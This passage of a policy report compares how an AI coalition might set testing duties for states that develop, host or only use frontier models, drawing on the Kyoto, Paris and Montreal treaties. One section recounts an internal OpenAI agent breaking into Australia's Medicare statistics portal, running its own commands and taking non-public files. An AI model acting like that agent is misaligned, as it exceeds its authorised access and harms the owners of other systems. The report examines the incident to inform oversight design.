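# Should States With and Without Frontier AI Developers Face Different Testing Conditions to Join an AI Coalition?

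## The question: three kinds of state and what a testing condition asks of them

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Data centres in more countries run those models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Governments that want to manage the dangers together therefore start from unequal positions, and any coalition they form must decide what to require of each.

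A coalition is a group of states that cooperate on advanced AI under agreed terms and may refuse or expel members. Its entry terms are what a state must do, accept or show to join, and they can concern almost anything. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for minerals, chips and models, gives a recent example. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that a draft State Department letter would stop its signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters reported the draft in August but could not establish whether the department would ever send it.

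A testing condition is an entry term that requires someone to evaluate the most capable models under a state's authority for dangerous abilities and failures of control. Dangerous abilities include helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. A failure of control is a model doing something its operators did not intend or cannot stop. The question is whether this condition should be the same for a state whose law governs a company like OpenAI as for a state that only buys what OpenAI sells.

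### What a testing condition can contain

Domestic rules on frontier AI already contain most of what a testing condition would need. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules as they stood in June 2026. Six were bills in American states. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine call for developers to assess a model's risks and act on what they find, but they differ on the details that a coalition would have to specify.

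Timing is one of these. The familiar form is evaluation before release, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a finished model. In the United States, the testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the country's safety institute (a government body that evaluates advanced models). According to CSIS, the center has early-access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a federal order of June 2026 kept such access voluntary. But developers' own staff use models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and some models never go on sale. A testing condition can cover these models too if it applies to internal use. Australia's planned standards go some way towards this because they would require security controls at every stage of development and deployment, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator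 after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The rules also differ on who does the testing. Illinois requires developers to use an outside evaluator. California and New York dropped that requirement before enactment, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used one. The EU code requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find adequate experts. Companies complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the EU's AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that firms should not "grade their own homework". The exception for when experts are unavailable would matter a good deal in a coalition because some members would have very few experts.

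Reporting covers both test results and incidents that happen despite testing. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group with international contributors, recommends that evaluators state the scope and limits of each test and distinguish what a model can do without safeguards from what it can do with them. Otherwise, two governments could test the same model and reach conclusions that can't be compared. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely in the CSIS comparison. New York sets 72 hours. California and Illinois typically allow 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The EU code has four tiers, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms. Under each of these rules, reports go to the authorities of the jurisdiction that wrote it, so a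 coalition would have to decide which other members to inform and how quickly.

The last possible element is a power to halt a model, either by refusing its release or by switching it off once it is running. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the idea. A coalition that made shutdown part of its testing condition would be asking for more than these states have required of companies within their borders.

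### The three kinds of state

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. States fall into three kinds, depending on where such developers and their machines are.

- A **developer home state** is one whose law governs a frontier developer because the developer has its base there.
- A **host state** has large data centres on its territory that train or run advanced models, whoever owns the models.
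- A **deploying state** is one whose people, firms and government use advanced models that others make and mostly run elsewhere.

The classes overlap. Almost every country outside the United States and China is a deploying state to some degree, so the important distinction is which other class it belongs to. The classifications below are judgments as of late 2026.

| State | Main class | Also | Grounds |
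|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer home | Host | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI; very large data centres |
| China | Developer home | Host | Strong domestic developers; runs its own models at scale |
| France | Developer home | Host, deploying | Mistral, which now also hosts other companies' models |
| South Korea | Deploying | Developer home, arguably | Several domestic models, short of the best |
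| United Arab Emirates | Host | Developer home, arguably | Abu Dhabi data-centre campus for US firms; state-backed Falcon models |
| Malaysia | Host | Deploying | Data-centre cluster in Johor |
| Japan | Deploying | Host | Heavy use of foreign models; large domestic computing cluster planned |
| Australia | Deploying | Host | No frontier developer; growing data-centre sector |

"Arguably" appears twice because the phrase "at or near the highest level" has no precise threshold. South Korea produced eight of the models on a widely used list of notable systems in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to its science ministry's figures, cited by Brookings. But a model can be notable without being at the frontier, and Brookings does not rank the Korean models with the best American and Chinese ones. France's status is also uncertain because Mistral, though it still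 trains models, has been moving into renting out computing capacity and relies on Nvidia hardware and Microsoft money.

A numerical threshold would settle the doubt but create another, about whether it picks out the right states. Regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, coupled with a revenue test, and the EU's top tier starts at 10²⁵. According to a count by the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, only three models were above the higher threshold as of May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI, and around fifteen more were between the two. On that count, a coalition that copied California's figure would have had only one developer home state, the United States. It would have left out China, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of who builds frontier AI.

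Australia, one of the hosts, plans laws for 2027 that may tighten oversight of data centres as well as AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

### What each kind of state can see and stop

A model is trained, tested and used internally, released, and then run daily on servers for its users. A state can see all of these stages only if they all happen within its borders.

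The home state can observe the early stages best. Its law covers the developer's offices, staff and records, so it can demand training logs and test results, send inspectors, or forbid a release. It can also stop exports, as the United States did in June 2026 when it restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But a home state might not use these powers. In September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that Washington was still weighing whether to give it legal force.

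A developer's home state has more trouble seeing how its models are used abroad. While the developer serves foreign customers from its own servers, it can keep records that the state might demand. Once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without anyone in the home state knowing. Many of the strongest Chinese models circulate this way. The Chinese government can regulate how a Chinese company trains such a model, but it has very little control over what a firm in São Paulo later does with it.

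A host state sees buildings, power consumption and chips. It can find out who rents the machines by making operators ask, roughly as California's S.B. 1047 would have done through "know your customer" duties on computing clusters. It can also withdraw a permit or cut the electricity. But it cannot easily tell what the machines are computing, because tenants keep their work confidential. To test a model on its territory, the host would need the cooperation of the tenant or the tenant's home state.

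Deploying states see the effects of AI in use, such as a hospital relying on a wrong answer or a ministry's network going down. They control market access and public purchasing, and they can test whatever the public can use. But they cannot inspect training, because the training data, the abandoned versions and the developer's internal test results all fall under another state's law. As the World Internet Conference notes, outsiders also cannot easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has fully put its safeguards in place. Published weights let a deploying state examine the whole model, but they do not include a record of how it was developed.

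Safety institutes can narrow the gap by working together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the agreement between the British and American institutes to share information, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. That test was to be on a publicly accessible model, so it would not cover models that a developer runs only privately.

### The Medicare portal breach

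Harm can cross these lines. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web connection) broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with spending data from Australia's health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

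The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to run its own instructions on the server, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

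OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. About 54 days passed before it recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and another nine before the news moved between government offices in Canberra.

The damage was slight. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at first that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. The files have since become public. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that he later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

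This case is awkward for a testing condition because the agent had not been released in Australia or anywhere else, so a test of the products on sale in Australia would have missed it. The United States had legal authority over the developer, but the intrusion happened on a server in another country. Some reporting duties would also have missed it. The catastrophes covered by American state laws start at around 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and a duty tied to those thresholds would not have applied to a break-in at a statistics portal.

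Australia has no frontier developer, but it can regulate frontier companies that operate there. The government plans a regulator that could penalise these companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White lists published safety frameworks and security controls among the other proposed duties. Together, these proposals contain most of a testing condition, but not a power to halt.

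### Three ways to vary the duties

A coalition can set different obligations for different members in three ways. The sample rules here are hypothetical and only illustrate how these differ.

Differentiation by status gives different duties to named or fixed classes of states. For example, a rule might read: *States listed in Annex A must have every frontier model evaluated before release; other members need not.* Suppose the annex lists the United States and China, and a developer then moves its largest training run to Malaysia. Malaysia would have no testing duty until the members amended the annex. A status rule therefore needs a procedure for graduation, which is a state's move from the lighter class to the heavier one. If the developer moved the run to Malaysia for the lighter rules, its move is called leakage.

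Differentiation by role attaches the duty to an activity, such as training, hosting or deploying, in whichever state it happens: *Any member on whose territory a developer trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must have that model evaluated before anyone uses it.* Under this rule, Malaysia would take on the duty when such a training run began there and lose it when the training stopped. France could owe one duty for the models Mistral trains and, if the coalition added a rule for hosting, another for the models Mistral hosts. Domestic law already distinguishes companies by role. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts its main duties on those that provide models and light ones on those that only adapt them. The World Internet Conference proposes a similar principle for cooperation in general, that responsibilities should follow actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications.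 The coalition would still have to specify who is responsible when the roles are split across a border, for instance when an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi.

Differentiation by capacity gives every member the same duty but varies the deadline, the procedure or the help they receive. Such a rule might read: *Every member must evaluate the frontier models its government uses; members without a safety institute have three extra years and may rely on another member's tests.* Capacity varies widely between countries. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information, fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and five for controlling risks and permissions in deployment. Thirteen of the 24 were high-income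 countries, so the shares might well be lower in a wider sample.

An agreement can also combine the three. It could assign one duty to a list of states, base another on a rule about training, and give poorer members extra time to meet both. The climate, ozone and nuclear treaties combine them in quite different proportions.

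## Climate law: common but differentiated responsibilities from Kyoto to Paris

Climate law has used two of these methods. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for a fixed list of states. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave every state the same basic duties and let developing countries report in less detail if they needed to. Governments justified both with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which some groups now want to apply to AI.

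### The principle and its two grounds

The principle comes from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which nearly all governments joined. Under Article 3(1) of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead.

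The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities combines two reasons for asking more of some states than of others. The first is contribution to the problem, since states that have emitted more greenhouse gas owe more of the remedy. The second is capacity to act, since states with more money and expertise can do more, whoever caused the problem. In 1992, both reasons pointed to largely the same countries. The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* states in its preamble that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and these countries were also the richest. But the preamble also states that developing countries' share would grow.

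Responsibility and capacity do not always go together. A small state that grew rich on banking has plenty of capacity but little responsibility, while a poor state with old coal-fired steelworks may have the reverse. Measuring responsibility also requires choosing a start date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, cited an estimate that about 58% of all human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came before 1990. States' shares of responsibility therefore look quite different depending on whether the count begins in 1850 or 1990.

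### Kyoto's fixed list

The Convention already gave different groups of states different obligations. Annex I listed the industrialised countries, including former communist states in Europe. Annex II listed a richer subset that also had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Every party had to produce an inventory of its emissions and a programme to limit them, but only Annex I states had to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels.

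Kyoto set numerical targets for that extra duty. It bound 37 states and the European Union to cut emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and set no targets for developing countries. Targets within the bound group varied considerably. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21%, while Spain could emit 15% more.

The list was a poor guide to wealth, as figures in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) show. Romania, which ranked 99th in the world by income per person in 2009, had a target, while South Korea and Israel, both richer, did not. The list was also hard to change. Under Article 4(2)(f) of the Convention, the parties can amend the annexes only with the approval of the state concerned, so no state could be moved onto Annex I against its will. Cyprus and Malta moved onto it after they joined the European Union. No large emerging economy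 did, and none seems to have had much reason to.

In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any protocol with new limits for Annex I states unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy. The first demand left room for developing countries to have easier targets, as long as they had some, so it was milder than people often remember. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The United States had promised a 7% cut, but according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, its emissions rose by 17% between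 1990 and 2008.

China's growth made the Senate's complaint harder to answer. Chinese emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Its emissions per person grew by 5.1% a year from 1995 to 2007, the fastest rate among the 40 countries in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011). Throughout this period, China had the same legal status as Chad. But a good part of its emissions came from making goods for export. In 2007, the emissions from producing China's exports exceeded those from producing its imports by an amount equal to about 27% of its domestic emissions. China's contribution is therefore smaller if one attributes emissions to the country that buys the goods rather than the one that makes them.

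Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting emissions to 6% below 1990 levels, but by the end of the 2000s its emissions were about 17% above those levels. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He argued that a treaty without targets for the United States and China could not work, and that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first target period ended.

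Kyoto's defenders can fairly reply that its architects meant the list as a first step, with rich countries going first and others following once their economies had grown. But countries had not agreed when or how the others would follow. The parties adopted a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, again only for some Annex I states, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

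### How much production moved

Much of the emissions growth in exempt countries would have happened without Kyoto. Leakage is only the part that moved there because of the treaty, so researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to do this in two studies, each using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007.

The first, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, compared each country's domestic emissions with its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from producing everything its residents consume or invest in, wherever it was made. Countries chose whether to accept a Kyoto target, and those that did may have been about to cut emissions anyway. To address this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrument, a variable that predicts which countries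 took on a target but that they assume has no effect of its own on emissions. They then compared how emissions changed in countries with and without targets.

"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" found that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% compared with what they would otherwise have been. Carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from producing imported goods, did not fall, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The paper concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect on world-wide emissions".

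The instrument is open to doubt because governments that support international courts may also be more likely to favor carbon taxes and wind farms, in which case the estimated effect of Kyoto would include the effects of other policies. Timing is also a problem. Most countries ratified in 2002, the first year of China's membership in the World Trade Organization, so imports from China would have surged even without a climate treaty.

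The second study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015), deals with this better. It follows trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries and calculates the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, including emissions by the makers' suppliers. It also includes a separate control for every country in every year. These controls remove anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners alike, such as a general boom in Chinese exports, but they would not remove a boom aimed mainly at Europe. With these controls in place, the study tests whether a country with a target imported more carbon from partners without one.

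Kyoto commitments raised the carbon embodied in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%. In the working paper, Aichele and Felbermayr attribute roughly half of this increase to importing more goods and the rest to dirtier production. An estimate based on year-to-year changes was only 2%, which they treat as a lower bound. Leakage was clear in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals and paper, but textiles showed none.

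The 8% applies to the carbon in goods bought from exempt countries, not to the share of regulated emissions that moved abroad. It is a noticeable effect for a treaty with fairly mild targets. Production moved mainly in industries where energy was a large part of the cost. In AI, testing a frontier model probably costs much less than training it, so the expense alone gives a developer little reason to train somewhere else. A long delay before release, or a regulator with the power to block release, would give a stronger reason.

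### Paris: one reporting system, with allowances

After Kyoto, negotiators gave up assigning targets. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, every party sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The agreement still uses the words "developed" and "developing", but it has no annex listing the countries in each group.

Reporting changed in a similar way. Under the Convention, Annex I states filed detailed inventories every year while the others filed updates every two years, and the two groups had different reviews. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement put all parties into one system, with flexibility for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". Reporting is the part of climate law closest to a testing condition, since both require a state to produce technical information that outsiders can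 check.

Governments settled the details at Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, in a decision numbered 18/CMA.1. The rules say exactly where a state may do less and how much less. These are some of the allowances:

| Reporting duty | Standard rule | Minimum with flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases covered | Seven | Three, plus any others in the state's target or earlier reports |
| Years covered | Every year since 1990 | The base year or period of the state's target, and every year from 2020 |
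| Age of the latest data | Two years | Three years |
| Main sources to analyse closely | Those that make up 95% of emissions | Those that make up 85% |
| Uncertainty of the estimates | In numbers | In words, where data are lacking |

A developing country claims an allowance in the report itself. For example, it might be unable to estimate its emissions of some industrial gases because its customs office keeps no usable records of imported refrigerants.

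1. It finds the rule on gases and checks that the rule contains an allowance. It cannot invent one where the text has none.
2. It states in its report that it is using the allowance under that rule.
3. It explains briefly what it lacks, in this case the customs records.
4. It gives its own estimate of when it will have fixed the problem, say 2030.

No committee has to approve the claim. Technical experts review the report and can point out errors and suggest improvements, but the Katowice rules forbid them to review whether the country needed the allowance. A country may also choose to have the experts do their review together in one place instead of visiting the country.

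The procedure therefore relies on publicity, because a government that keeps claiming the same weakness must keep saying so in public and moving its own deadline. Poor countries got a system that does not judge them for being poor, and donors got a list of the help each one needs. But a capable state can also claim weakness, and nobody may formally contradict it. The Paris Agreement has no list of developing countries, so China can use the procedure just as Malawi can. Paris did keep one fixed class, the least developed countries and small island states, which may report when they choose without showing that they lack anything.

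A coalition on AI could copy most of this. A member with no specialists in biological misuse could name the test it could not run, explain why, and give a date for running it. The fixed minimums would also be worth copying, because they prevent an allowance from becoming an exemption. The ban on questioning a claim is harder to defend for AI, because the one frontier model a country fails to evaluate may be the model that causes the harm, whereas leaving a minor gas out of one country's inventory makes the global total only slightly wrong.

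### The advisory opinion of July 2025

Governments still disagreed about how far the principle excused states from acting. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change, and the Court answered with an advisory opinion in July 2025. Such opinions are not binding, but lawyers and negotiators treat them as weighty statements of the law.

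The Court endorsed both grounds, historical contribution and present capability. The Court also said that the principle helps courts and governments interpret existing obligations but does not create new ones. Those existing obligations include the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a climate treaty.

The Court moved well away from Kyoto's approach to classifying states. It held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It placed a middle group between the richest and poorest states, made up of states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. States must take greater care as their capacity grows, and limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. On this reading,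 states graduate continuously without anyone amending a list, although someone still has to judge how far each state has developed.

The International Court of Justice also found that states are not entirely free in choosing their own targets. Filing a target as a formality does not fulfil a state's duty, because the duty also covers the target's content.

The Court said all states should require environmental impact assessments for particularly significant projects that would add to emissions within their jurisdiction or control. The duty depends on the project, so a developing country that approves a very large coal plant must require an assessment just as Germany would. A state's capacity affects how much care it must take, but doesn't remove the duty. In this report's terms, this is differentiation by role, with some differentiation by capacity. A testing condition could work the same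 way for any state where a developer trains a frontier model.

### The United States leaves

The Paris Agreement addressed much of the Senate's 1997 complaint, since it required China to set a target and report on it like everyone else. The United States still withdrew for a second time, effective 27 January 2026, according to the depositary notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

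President Donald Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Convention in a memorandum of 7 January 2026. In a fact sheet from the same day, quoted in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the White House said that many of the bodies the country was leaving "promote radical climate policies". The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States is still a party. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has announced that it will leave.

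The United States may not stay outside the Paris Agreement. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that the federal government stayed away from the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but American lawmakers and governors went and promised that the country would rejoin. The Biden administration rejoined in 2021 after the first withdrawal, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP).

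This history should lower expectations of what well-designed entry terms can achieve. The United States, the largest historical emitter, refused to ratify Kyoto, which set unequal duties, and later left the Paris Agreement, even though its duties were much more equal. In 1997 senators objected to how Kyoto would share the burden. By 2026 the White House objected to climate policies themselves, an objection that no change in the shares would have resolved. An AI coalition faces a similar risk because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

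### Carrying the principle into AI

The first calls to apply the principle to AI were about energy use. Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, proposed reviving it to address AI's carbon footprint, partly because a few privileged countries were getting most of the technology's benefits.

By 2026 advocates wanted to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI governance as a whole. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups in developing countries, issued a joint statement before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports their argument that people in the South do the poorly paid work that goes into training models, and their countries supply minerals, land, energy and water, yet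 they have little say in how companies develop AI and get little of the benefit. The networks also argued that an unequal world economy holds back the South's infrastructure and skills. They therefore wanted international cooperation on AI to rest on this principle, and richer countries to commit to supporting AI that the South builds and runs for itself.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a related argument at the same meeting without using the phrase. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as first of all a development issue. It argues that most developing countries lack the means to build, govern or benefit from AI, and risk lasting dependence on foreign systems, some trained on their own national data.

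In an earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) focused on danger rather than fairness. They argued that researchers were wrong to assume that countries such as India and Singapore would play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. Developers might train dangerous models on supercomputers or in data centres there, and local programmers might modify powerful models that others had published. Companies also relied on workers in some of these countries to rate models' answers during training. They proposed steps governments could take at each of these points, including duties for states that host computing. If they are right about the risks, a Kyoto-style exemption for developing countries would be a mistake, because it would leave out some of the places where the danger could arise.

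#### Does "contribution to the problem" have a counterpart?

A country's responsibility depends on the problem in question. The two networks mostly mean responsibility for inequality and exploitation. A testing condition deals with dangerous models, and a country with no frontier developer could still bear a large share of the blame for inequality.

Home states are the obvious contributors to the dangers that testing addresses, because their companies train the models and their laws allow it. But the comparison with climate is weak in three ways.

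Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions from 1950 still warm the planet. Most old AI models do not add to today's danger. A model trained in 2022 and since withdrawn by its developer is no longer a threat, although published weights stay in circulation and later models build on earlier research. Historical responsibility, which did so much to justify Annex I, is therefore a much weaker reason to treat states differently in an AI coalition. The relevant fact is who is training and releasing models now, and a rule based on that differentiates states by role.

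Small contributions also matter more in AI than in climate. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so exempting a country with few emissions adds little to climate change. But a single dangerous model could do great harm, even if its home state never produced another. A small share of the world's AI development is therefore a poor reason to excuse a state from testing.

Climate economists can attribute emissions to the people who consume the goods, as Aichele and Felbermayr did with carbon footprints. One could similarly assign a share of the responsibility for AI to its users. American models received about 93% of visits to the main language-model platforms in August 2025, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND that Lean cites. Those visits came from all over the world, and customers abroad help to pay for the next training run. On this view, deploying states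 could reasonably owe money towards testing, though they would still lack the training records that part of it depends on.

Capacity carries over to AI testing more easily, because governments differ so much in their means to test. That difference is a reason to give some of them more time or help, but it does not justify leaving a model untested because its developer is in a poor country. The Court's refusal to accept a general exemption supports the same conclusion.

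#### Lighter testing, or money and access?

The advocates mostly ask for resources and a voice. In Lean's account, the two networks want support for locally led AI infrastructure and a global public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. None of the demands in that account is for lighter testing, and some would make the rules stricter, such as a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The networks' objection to a "one-size-fits-all" approach concerns cross-border data flows.

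The South Centre comes closer to asking for different rules. It wants regulation to aim for "interoperability, not uniformity", with room for countries to try approaches that suit local conditions. A government could cite that to resist a common testing standard. But in the same statement, the South Centre asks for developing countries to take a real part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and for help in building institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". It also asks for a global fund and mandatory technology sharing.

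In effect, these groups are asking to be able to test, which is nearly the opposite of the freedom from binding targets that developing countries won at Kyoto. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with its grace periods and fund, is a closer model for what these groups want.

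## The Montreal Protocol: the same duties, later dates and paid help for Article 5 states

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Rich and poor countries both had to give up CFCs, but developing countries got later deadlines and money to help them. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

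### Who qualifies, and what happens above the limit

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the treaty text now in force, sets the later deadlines. To qualify, a state must be a developing country whose annual use of the substances in Annex A (the main CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers) was below 0.3 kilograms per person on the day it joined or at some time before 1 January 1999. The treaty does not define "developing country", so the parties keep a list.

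For a country of 50 million people, the limit is 50 million × 0.3 kg, or 15,000 tonnes a year. These are weighted tonnes because the parties count each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. A tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten. If this country used 6,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 1,000 tonnes of halon 1301, its total of 16,000 weighted tonnes would be over the limit.

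A state that qualifies is called an Article 5 party, and it could delay the main controls by ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, so Article 5 parties had until 2010. The rich countries later moved their own deadline up to 1996, which widened the gap to 14 years.

Article 5 parties had some duties during the delay. Their use could not exceed 0.3 kg per person, and when their cuts began, they had to measure them from that limit or from their average use in 1995–97, whichever was lower. If the country of 50 million had averaged 5,000 tonnes, it had to cut from 5,000 tonnes rather than from the 15,000 tonnes the limit allowed.

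A developing country that exceeded the limit from the start did not get the delay. For this reason, *Decision V/4* (1993) left Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates outside Article 5. The parties were more lenient with a state that exceeded the limit after gaining Article 5 status. Under *Decision IV/15* (1992), it could ask them to consider its case individually, and a committee would then look for an amicable solution, such as a schedule of reductions with technical and financial help.

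The parties also responded in steps when states missed their cuts. In one decision recorded by the Ozone Secretariat, they kept assisting the states concerned but warned them that if they did not return to compliance, the parties might stop other countries from supplying them with CFCs.

### The Multilateral Fund

The parties set up the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990. Under *Article 10* of the Protocol (Ozone Secretariat), countries outside Article 5 pay into it on the UN scale of assessments, which largely follows national income. The Fund covers Article 5 parties' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra money they spend to comply.

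Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on equipment for a CFC-free coolant and $300,000 on patents and retraining. It would have spent $500,000 replacing old machines anyway, and the new line saves $400,000 in materials. Subtracting those two amounts leaves an incremental cost of $1.4 million. The parties' list of eligible costs in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* covers all these items, as well as the cost of closing factories early and of substitutes that a country has to import. The Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period.

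The United States paid a quarter of the first contributions, $13.3 million a year. As developing countries outside Article 5, Singapore owed $69,041 a year and the United Arab Emirates owed $119,253.

An executive committee of seven Article 5 parties and seven other parties approves the larger projects. If its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose conditions or approve funding alone. Biermann's *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls these equal voting powers an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations.

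Article 5 also protects recipients if the promised money or technology does not arrive. An Article 5 party that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply for this reason can notify the Secretariat. The parties cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the matter.

By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the parties' own group of experts. The parties refill the Fund every three years. Most recently, in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier periods.

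The new money is nearly a third less than in the previous period and the smallest amount since the Fund's first three years, even before inflation. It's also far below the $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion that the expert panel estimated was necessary, according to Ozone Secretariat records of a July meeting. The large sum left over gives donors an argument for paying less, but the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already described the underspending as a series of missed opportunities in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025).

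### What brought in China and India

China and India did not join the treaty in 1987. They used very little CFC per person, but together they had about two billion people. Even under the limit of 0.3 kg per person, they could have raised their use to about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in the mid-1980s. Other governments therefore badly needed both countries to join and to accept a schedule with an end date.

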